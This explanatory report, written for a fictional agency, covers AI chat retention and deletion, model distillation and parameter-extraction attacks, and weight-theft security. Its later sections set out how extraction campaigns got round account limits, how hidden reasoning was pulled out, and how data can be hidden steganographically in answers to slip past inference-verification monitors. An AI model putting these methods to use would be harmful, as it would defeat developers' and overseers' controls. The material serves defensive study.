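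Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied the court: far fewer logs, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties may use the evidence. Removing names only partly protects long conversations.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) says they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models reproducing protected books and articles. The judge told the parties to agree on a way to remove identifying details from these logs too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

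The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026) in court papers, asked for sanctions on 9 July. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable, and that some deletions continued after the preservation order. OpenAI had earlier denied under oath that it deleted data in response to the lawsuit. In August, it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of the copyright claims without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes the competing arguments.

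The agency can prepare for a lawsuit against its supplier. Its contract should require the contractor and the model company to report any preservation demand that affects the agency's answers, unless the law forbids them to do so. The agency should also find out in advance whether they can separate its answers from other customers' data.

### What "zero retention" covers

The 2025 order affected customers of only some products. The table is based on OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

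| OpenAI product | Who controls retention | Normal deletion | Covered by the 2025 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Within 30 days of the user deleting a chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user | Within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators | Within 30 days | No |
| Ordinary API | The customer, for data that a feature stores | Logs go after 30 days | Yes |
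| API with Zero Data Retention | Nothing to control in the logs | OpenAI does not log inputs or outputs | No |

The court excluded Enterprise customers from its order to preserve answers, but a different court might not. Zero-retention customers had stronger protection because OpenAI had no stored answers to preserve. A small firm on the Team plan may have thought of itself as a business customer, but the order treated its chats like a consumer's.

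"Zero retention" has no standard legal meaning, so a buyer has to compare what each provider promises to discard. OpenAI's version exempts flagged images and some API functions. Microsoft's extended prompt caching can leave data derived from an answer on a drive even if a service keeps no logs. Google's Private AI Compute keeps nothing after a session, but it serves features on personal devices and would not replace the agency's assistant.

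An agency should ask each provider about logs, caches, saved files, safety reviews and any outside search service that the model uses. Even if the model company retains nothing, the contractor can still keep its chat history, so the agency needs a promise of zero retention from every company that handles the answer.

### Deleting one answer

Suppose an employee asked the assistant to summarise a colleague's medical file and deletes the chat on 1 March. The contractor has to do the following:

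1. Check whether a court order, an investigation or a records law requires it to keep the chat. If so, it moves the chat to a restricted store and stops there.
2. Find every copy by searching for the conversation's identifier. This works only if each system recorded the identifier when it saved its copy.
3. Withdraw any shared links and remove the chat from the employee's screen.
4. Delete the chat from the main database. Many systems only mark a chat as deleted at first and erase it later.
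5. Remove it from search indexes, including embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Someone who obtains an embedding can sometimes reconstruct part of the text.
6. Clear the caches, or confirm when they will expire.
7. Tell the model company and any other supplier to delete their copies, and get a reply.
8. Let the backups expire, and tell the employee when the last one will.

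Backups usually take longest to clear, because removing one chat from a snapshot can mean rebuilding the whole snapshot. If the contractor takes 30 days to erase the chat from its main database, a backup made on 30 March will still contain it. If backups are kept for 35 days, that one expires on 4 May, about nine weeks after the employee pressed "delete". If the contractor restores the backup before then, the chat will return. The contractor should therefore keep a list of deleted chats' identifiers and delete those chats again after every restoration.

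This process doesn't cover employees' downloads and screenshots. The agency can search its own devices for them, but it can't recall a copy that someone has emailed to a supplier.

Deleting the chat also doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The most reliable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before that training, retrain without the chat and delete the later versions. If the contractor fine-tunes its model on the first of each month and used the chat in February, a deletion request in mid-June would mean discarding the five versions from February to June. Researchers have developed methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a model to suppress particular information. These need less computation than retraining, but it is hard to show that they remove the information completely.

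### Destroying the key

Destroying an encryption key can delete many copies of a chat at once. If the contractor encrypts each chat with a separate key, using a strong cipher such as AES-256, and later destroys every copy of that key, the encrypted data remains in the database and backups but nobody can read it.

Deleting answers by destroying the encryption key works only for copies that the contractor encrypted with that key. A search index may contain readable passages, and an export may use a different key or none. A backup of the key system may also still contain the key. If the agency encrypts everything with one key, destroying it to delete a single chat would make all the others unreadable too.

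Using more keys allows more precise deletion. But one key per conversation would require about nine million new keys a year, and accidentally losing one would destroy a chat that somebody needed. If the agency instead used one key per employee per month, it would need only 120,000 a year. It could then delete old chats month by month and use ordinary deletion for single conversations.

Destroying an encryption key also requires the same legal check as any other deletion. If a court has ordered a company to preserve its logs, destroying the key would destroy the evidence as effectively as erasing the disks.

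### What a deletion certificate can prove

A deletion certificate, such as the one GSA's March draft required, shows that a named person stated on a specific date that the data had been deleted. If the statement is false, the agency has good evidence for a claim against the contractor. But the certificate can't prove that no copy remains, because that person may not know about a forgotten export or an engineer's test database.

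A useful deletion certificate lists the systems and suppliers it covers, the deletion method for each, the date the last backup expires, and anything the contractor has kept. A certificate that says only "We have deleted all customer data" is much less useful, because an auditor has nothing specific to check.

The agency can test part of the contractor's claim that it has deleted the agency's data. Before the contract ends, an employee could put an invented phrase, such as the name of a supplier that doesn't exist, into several chats. After the deletion, the agency could watch the contractor search its databases, logs and restored backups for that phrase. Finding it would show that the deletion had failed. Finding nothing would be reasonable evidence that the chats are gone from those systems, but not from any system left out of the search.

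## Limiting what account holders can copy through a model's answers

An account holder can misuse answers that the service was right to deliver. A rival can collect a million answers on chosen subjects, which together show how the model handles those subjects, and train its own model on them. Safeguards on single answers don't prevent this, so an operator has to judge what an account, or a group of accounts, collects over time.

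### Abilities, parameters and training data

People use a model's answers to copy its abilities, its parameters (the individual weights) or the text it learned from.

| What the copier is after | What it takes | What the copier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities, through distillation | Thousands to millions of answers on chosen subjects, and the computing power to train another model | A different model that performs like the original on those subjects |
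| Parameters | An interface that returns numbers as well as text | Exact values for a small part of the model |
| Training data | Prompts that lead the model to repeat text it has memorised, and a way to recognise genuine text | Passages from documents, possibly with personal details |

None of these methods gives the copier the file of weights, which an intruder would have to steal.

In distillation, the copier writes prompts, collects a "teacher" model's answers, and trains a "student" model to answer the same prompts in the same way. The copier can also have the teacher set tasks for the student or grade its attempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains and how much computing power the copier has. Developers also often distil their own models to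 make smaller, cheaper versions.

Recovering training data from a model is difficult because models also invent plausible text. A stranger often can't tell which details in a reply come from the training data, but someone who has the first half of a disciplinary letter can ask the model to continue it and may recognise a true detail. This is another reason for the fictional agency to keep personnel files out of fine-tuning.

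### How researchers recovered a layer for under $20

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that customers could work out exact parameters of commercial models through an ordinary API. They recovered the last layer, which turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into a score for every token it might write next:

scores = W × h

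The summary, h, is a list of numbers, and W is the layer's table of weights. Suppose h has 1,024 numbers and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so that W contains about 51 million weights. Each prompt produces 50,000 scores, but they can't vary freely because they are all computed from the 1,024 numbers in h. Each set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 basic patterns. An attacker who collects the scores for 2,000 different prompts can use standard linear algebra to count the patterns, which gives the length of h. The same methods can find the patterns themselves, which gives W except for a change of coordinates that makes no difference to the answers.

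The APIs didn't return every score, but some reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise the ranking of chosen tokens. An attacker could therefore make each token appear in the reported results in turn.

For less than $20, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, for which h had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the length of h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. A single layer isn't enough to run a model. Other researchers have recovered other pieces, such as the method a model uses to pick its next token, according to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024).

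OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards to make the attack harder. An operator can prevent this version by withholding token probabilities, or by reporting probabilities that a customer's adjustments don't affect. Withholding them inconveniences researchers, who use them to measure how confident a model is. It also slows distillation a little, because a student model learns more from "yes, 70 per cent; no, 20 per cent" than from "yes", but a copier can still distil a model from its text alone.

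### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

Many models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. These traces are especially useful for distillation because they show the student model how to reach an answer. Most providers hide them or show customers only a summary. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported attempts to extract these traces.

| Company and date of report | Whom it blamed | Reported size | Average per account |
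|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | Not given |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts | About 670 |
| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days | 4 |

In Google's case, the prompts told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the same language as the question. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google noticed the campaign in real time and says it protected the reasoning traces. It attributes such attempts in general to private companies and researchers worldwide, a wider group than the Chinese laboratories American officials usually discuss.

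Anthropic made more specific accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts asked the model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would give DeepSeek something like a reasoning trace without access to the real one. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

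In early July, OpenAI saw the first signs of a campaign to distil its models. The users got the models to reproduce hidden reasoning in a readable form, but OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that they did not break its encryption or reach other people's stored conversations. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. It has since fixed the fault.

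There is little public evidence of who was behind these campaigns. Anthropic says it matched network addresses, account details and infrastructure to each laboratory, and that other companies saw the same activity, but it has not published the underlying data. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence against Moonshot. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. According to The News, DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about similar accusations OpenAI made to Congress in February.

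The NSA, CISA and the FBI supported the accusations in a joint advisory of September 2026. They named the same three laboratories along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. They also made the strong claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory contains at least one error in its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The error doesn't disprove the general accusation, which several companies made separately, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

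### Why a limit on each account misses them

A rate limit of the kind ETSI suggests, set at 200 answers a day, would stop a single account at the fictional agency from drawing 2,000 and would rarely affect an employee who averages ten. But it would have done little against the campaign Anthropic described, in which 24,000 accounts made sixteen million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Spread over 60 days, that would be about 11 a day per account, roughly the same as one of the agency's employees.

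Some accounts were busier than others. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which works out to at least 3,400 exchanges per account. Over 60 days, that could be as few as 57 a day. The users OpenAI caught averaged two prompts a day at the height of their campaign. A daily limit low enough to catch those users would make the service useless to most others.

Providers therefore look for accounts that appear to be working together. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for data analysis with complete reasoning seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Copiers respond by mixing their distillation requests with those of unrelated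 customers, as one reseller network did while running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The agency's own traffic could easily look suspicious. Its 10,000 employees send questions to the model company through one contractor's servers, on one bill, and every question starts with the same system prompt. Many employees ask about the same narrow subjects, and their software requests sources and reasons. The contractor should explain this to the model company before the service starts and agree on a person to call if an automatic system suspends the account.

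Identity checks make each false account more expensive. Anthropic tightened them for education, security research and start-up programmes, which copiers had exploited most, and OpenAI strengthened its sign-up process. Neither has published figures on how much the checks alone achieved. If a check added $10 to the price of a false account, 24,000 accounts would cost an extra $240,000. A well-funded company could afford that amount, which is about 4 per cent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training a model, a figure the US agencies consider misleadingly low. The checks also mean more forms for the students and independent researchers those programmes serve, some of whom may lack the required documents.

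### Hiding the model's reasoning

The evidence for hiding reasoning traces is better. Anthropic trained student models on traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Students trained on the full traces scored 80.4 per cent, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, according to 许's Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in programming and defensive security work. Showing summaries instead of full traces clearly helps, but a student that scores 71.8 per cent is still very capable. Without the students' scores before this training, we cannot tell how much of its benefit the summaries removed.

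Hiding the traces only works if customers can't get the model to reveal them. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 therefore can't edit the conversation history they send to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, which stops copiers from changing the context and trying again. Older models can't read the newer models' reasoning. A classifier checks for attempts to extract traces, and accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits.

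OpenAI has taken similar steps. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company's software now discards hidden reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, and checks that a model isn't passing its reasoning to outside tools. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to the 16,000 prompts OpenAI saw in two days in July, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. Copiers who find a new method could do better, since a company can test only the attacks it knows about.

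Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's measures together cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. If the same percentages applied to February's 16 million exchanges, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain, and even the lower figure is more than the total for DeepSeek's alleged campaign. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A provider that does nothing keeps that income, and copiers can move to whichever capable model has the weakest protection.

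These defences also affect customers who are not trying to copy the model. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000. For the agency, that could still mean up to 100 wrongly blocked questions a day, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate. Anthropic also warns that developers may have to adjust software that rewrites earlier turns, for instance to shorten a long conversation. The agency's contractor should test any such software before moving to a newer model.

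Researchers also lose material when providers hide reasoning traces. Prominent early research used Gemini's traces before Google began hiding them, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Google probably did so for fear of distillation. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, sometimes in time to prevent damage. The loss is serious for an agency whose assistant can take actions, but less so for one whose assistant only looks up late suppliers. In its March draft, GSA asked contractors for summaries of the intermediate steps, so a provider could have met that requirement while hiding the full trace.

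### Altering answers, with or without notice

A provider can also keep answering a suspected copier but make the answers less useful. The US agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" in such cases, and Google says it has defences that can worsen a student model's performance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) studies one such method, antidistillation, which changes reasoning traces so that a student model learns less from them.

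Hidden alterations can harm innocent customers, who may rely on a slightly worse answer without knowing it was altered. If their question were blocked, they would know to rephrase it or complain. Professional copiers are more likely to notice an alteration, because they have systems for testing the quality of what they collect, according to the US agencies. An alteration could therefore mislead an agency's analyst for longer than a rival laboratory.

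Researchers had already criticised Anthropic for using hidden measures. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said that some safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness without the user's knowledge. It expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and promised to switch suspected distillation requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer describes the hidden safeguards as measures against distillation, but in the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that its measures against distillation were visible and that the hidden ones enforced its ban on using Claude to develop competing models.

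Visible measures are the better choice for a government customer, although WinBuzzer notes that they are easier for copiers to study. An agency could use its contract to require the provider to tell the agency whenever a safeguard has changed or replaced an answer.

To watermark an answer, the provider's software slightly favours certain words, without changing the answer's meaning, in a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. If a student model learns the pattern, the provider has some evidence of where the student's training data came from. Watermarks don't prevent copying, and a copier can weaken them by paraphrasing the answers before training. Anthropic did not mention a watermark in its evidence against the three laboratories. Watermarks affect ordinary users little as long as the pattern doesn't make the writing worse, though they might reveal that someone used AI.

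### Giving access only to approved customers

The strictest approach is restricted release, in which only approved customers can get outputs. This reduces the number of people who could copy the model, but the developer depends on its customers' security. If a developer approved 50 organisations with 1,000 users each, it would be relying on 50 IT departments to guard 50,000 accounts and close them when people left.

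Anthropic already refuses to sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but the February campaigns got around this by buying access from resellers. The US agencies describe a grey market of such services, known as "transfer stations", along with premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. A short list of approved organisations should be easier to police than a whole country, particularly if each user needs a hardware key and the provider checks which network a request comes from. But such a list would also keep out independent researchers who might find the model's faults, and give the developer more power to choose its critics.

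Resellers also endanger their own customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, identifies buying other people's conversations as a route that is difficult to close. A company that passes questions to a model and returns the answers can keep both and sell them. If an agency employee used a cheap reseller to avoid the official assistant, an answer about a confidential investigation could end up in a foreign laboratory's training data without anyone attacking the model company. Distillation doesn't usually threaten ordinary users' confidentiality, as Google says, but this is an exception. The agency should block unapproved AI services on its network.

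### What governments have done

The United States has made accusations and given advice, but by late 2026 it had not adopted a binding rule aimed specifically at distillation.

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum called NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models (PBS, 2026). The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). It committed the government to sharing intelligence with US developers and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable (The Next Web, *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*). Kratsios addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*), so it did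 not oblige AI companies to do anything. The advice in September's joint advisory is also voluntary.

Sponsors introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, in Congress on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. It had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

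The government could also use export controls. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the government had not listed any Chinese laboratory over distillation. Listing a company that already uses false accounts would probably not stop it from collecting answers, but could make it harder for the company to buy the chips it needs for training. According to Martindale, China warned in September that it would take "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

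### A broken contract or a security threat

One argument for treating distillation as ordinary competition is that the copiers were usually paying customers. They received answers that the service was willing to sell, and the providers did not lose their models. On this view, the copiers broke terms of service, and a company can respond by closing accounts or going to court. The line between illicit copying and standard industry practice is also uncertain, according to Fortune (2026). AI developers' own training practices make their complaints harder to defend. OpenAI is defending itself against publishers who say it trained on their articles without permission, and anyone who thinks such training is fair has to explain why training on a model's answers is theft. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai interpret the accusations as a new round of American technology controls, driven by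 unease about China's progress.

Those who consider distillation a security matter are more concerned with what happens after a model is copied. Developers work hard to stop their models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a student model can learn the abilities without the refusals. If its developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models. It also argues that distillation undermines chip export controls, because a laboratory with fewer chips can catch up by copying.

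The security argument is strong for a few dangerous abilities, but its supporters often apply it to everything a model can do. A student model that has learned to write better customer-service emails is a commercial problem. The security risk comes from a dangerous ability without safeguards, which a company could also produce by training a model from scratch. The argument also suits companies that want protection from cheaper rivals. Contract law is hard to rely on too, because a provider can't easily enforce its terms against a foreign company that opens thousands of accounts under false names. Opening those accounts is deceptive, whether or not distillation should be legal.

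The strictest protections, including restricted release, make sense for abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, with contracts and account bans for most other uses. Governments that impose sanctions should publish enough evidence for outsiders to check. Neither OpenAI nor the US agencies have done this yet.

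## Protecting the model's weights and other files

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation a company gets by distilling it. A leaked answer also does less damage than stolen weights. If a stranger reads the fictional agency's list of late suppliers, the harm is limited to what they can learn or infer from it. A theft of weights may not expose any customer's answers, but it lets the thief generate any number of new ones without the developer's knowledge.

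The thief also escapes many of the developer's limits, because these are often separate from the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 came with more classifiers to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 was available only by invitation. Anyone who stole the Fable 5 weights would have Mythos 5, without the classifiers. Other limits, such as a model's tendency to refuse certain requests, are in the weights, but a thief can remove them with further training.

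A developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but not someone who has stolen the weights. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to the restricted Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have ended their access by cancelling a key.

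### What the other files give away

Several smaller files also need protection.

| File | What it could give away | Sensible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Most of the finished model's abilities, perhaps from before the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests | The same as for the final weights, and deletion when no longer needed |
| Fine-tuned version | A customer's specialised model, and passages it memorised from the customer's documents | Access only for people who may read all the training documents |
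| System prompt | The operator's rules, the tools the assistant can use and hints about how to get round its limits | No passwords or personal details in the prompt, since users can often get a model to repeat it |
| Embeddings | Part of the text they represent | The same permissions as the original files |

Engineers often store a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of changes to the original weights. An adapter for a closed model is of little use to a thief who doesn't have that model. But if the agency had tuned a model that anyone can download, the thief could combine it with the stolen adapter and run the agency's version the same day.

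*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, covers the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems. This valuable knowledge isn't in any single file, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The report identifies 44 ways to steal it and proposes five security levels for protecting it, adapted from RAND's earlier scale for weights.

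### RAND's five security levels

That earlier scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, SL1 to SL5, each based on the strongest attacker the developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Strong passwords and prompt software updates |
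| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Multi-factor login, encrypted storage, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, checks on insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, protected memory while the weights are in use |
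| SL5 | Top-priority operation by such an agency | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, hardware limits on outgoing data |

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) instead places both companies below SL3.

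The exact ratings are uncertain, but Anthropic's August report supports the main conclusion. Anthropic's safeguards are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that exploit several previously unknown software flaws together. The company says no frontier developer currently meets the standard of protecting against these attackers.

The exception for insiders is broader than it sounds, because Anthropic's February report defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. They include anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights. A rating just below SL3 seems plausible, since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

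Anthropic's controls should still stop many other thieves. A criminal who stole an engineer's password would also need a physical security key, a device that Anthropic manages, a connection from an approved network, and a second employee's approval of the request for the weights. Anthropic also makes privileged cloud users sign in again every hour. Its August report lists ten controls, but the public version leaves out caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't judge how complete the protection is.

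A break-in doesn't always reach the weights. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, got into OpenAI's systems. It is worrying that such a small team could do this, but the weights should be behind further barriers.

Anthropic's report warns that protecting outputs with identity checks and defences against distillation can make stealing the weights more attractive, because these measures make it more expensive to use a model without its safeguards.

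### How long a theft would take

The servers that generate answers hold the weights and need a connection to the outside world. Limiting the speed of outgoing data makes both the weights and stored answers slower to steal. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 11.6 days to transfer.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights, for instance by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16, though this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. The last column of the table is for the text of the three million answers in the model company's 30-day log, which takes up 3.6 gigabytes at 300 tokens per answer and about four bytes per token.

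| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | The same weights at a quarter of the size | The agency's answers from 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 7 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 1 hour |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 29 days | 10 hours |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 289 days | 4.2 days |

A limit on outgoing data that gives the security team days to notice a theft of weights may give them only an hour to notice a theft of answers. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic from all the servers. If 10,000 servers could each send one megabyte per second, an intruder who controlled them all could send out the whole terabyte in 100 seconds.

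The agency's traffic would fit under a very low limit. With about 21 answers in progress, each at 50 tokens a second, the model produces about four kilobytes of text per second. Padding every token to 128 bytes would raise this to about 134 kilobytes. The model company should therefore apply the limit as the text leaves the machines that hold the weights, and have a separate server add the padding afterwards. Otherwise an intruder could replace the padding with stolen data.

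A large public service needs a much higher limit on outgoing data. If it sends 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, a limit that allows this traffic would also let an attacker copy out a one-terabyte model in about a day.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft of a voluntary standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a much stricter arrangement that keeps weights in isolated "weight enclaves", where hardware limits outgoing data even if all other defences fail. They acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To reduce outgoing data, they suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers, or sending totals instead of full results. Either measure also gives a distiller less to copy. The draft lists outputs among the assets to protect because they could help someone distil or reverse engineer a model.

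The arrangement would be expensive and inconvenient. Each enclave must be in a single building, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices, which might make training a model across several sites impractical. The wider network has no outside connections either, so the design suits a developer's internal research and could not serve the agency's assistant.

### Checking that an answer came from the model

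An intruder who controls the server can also hide stolen data inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. Suppose an accomplice asks the assistant an innocent question, and the model is about equally likely to write "late" or "overdue" in its answer. The intruder makes it write "late" to send a 0 or "overdue" to send a 1, and the sentence looks normal to anyone else either way.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a way to detect this. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and its software then picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, another computer should nearly always pick the same token. The check works as follows:

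1. The server that passes answers to customers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server reruns a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing it.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ by more than a set amount.

Some tokens differ even when nobody has interfered. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling, and this can change which token the model produces when two are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an uncompromised server is to produce each token, and flag the unlikely ones.

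On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, the researchers reduced the information an intruder could send unnoticed to less than 0.5 per cent, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from the service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. The agency's assistant writes 30 million tokens a day, so checking them all could produce up to 300,000 false flags at the higher rate and 3,000 at the lower.

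*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a version of this detector that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This version raised a false alarm on nearly every stream of honest traffic within 250 answers, and missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. The comparison is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine the flags, but it shows that an operator can't rely on flags on single tokens.

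Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score across many answers. The score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 10 per cent and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If 10 per cent of honest answers look suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't tend to push the score up. Six suspicious answers in a row would take the score past 200 and trigger an alarm.

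The full method averages seven scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious". The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the system runs, provided the prompts, model and software remain similar to those used to set q. A software update may therefore require setting q again.

The method caught every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Intruders who know the seed are harder to catch because they can limit their changes to tokens that were nearly tied. The method caught all such attacks on Qwen3-32B at about 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 within the 250 answers of each test.

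At 0.030 bits per token, an intruder using all of the agency's traffic would need about 24,000 years to steal a terabyte. Using all the traffic of the service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, the intruder would need nearly three years, by which time the model might be worth little. But the intruder could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about 28 answers, so the model company should keep customers' keys and stored chats off the machines that run the model.

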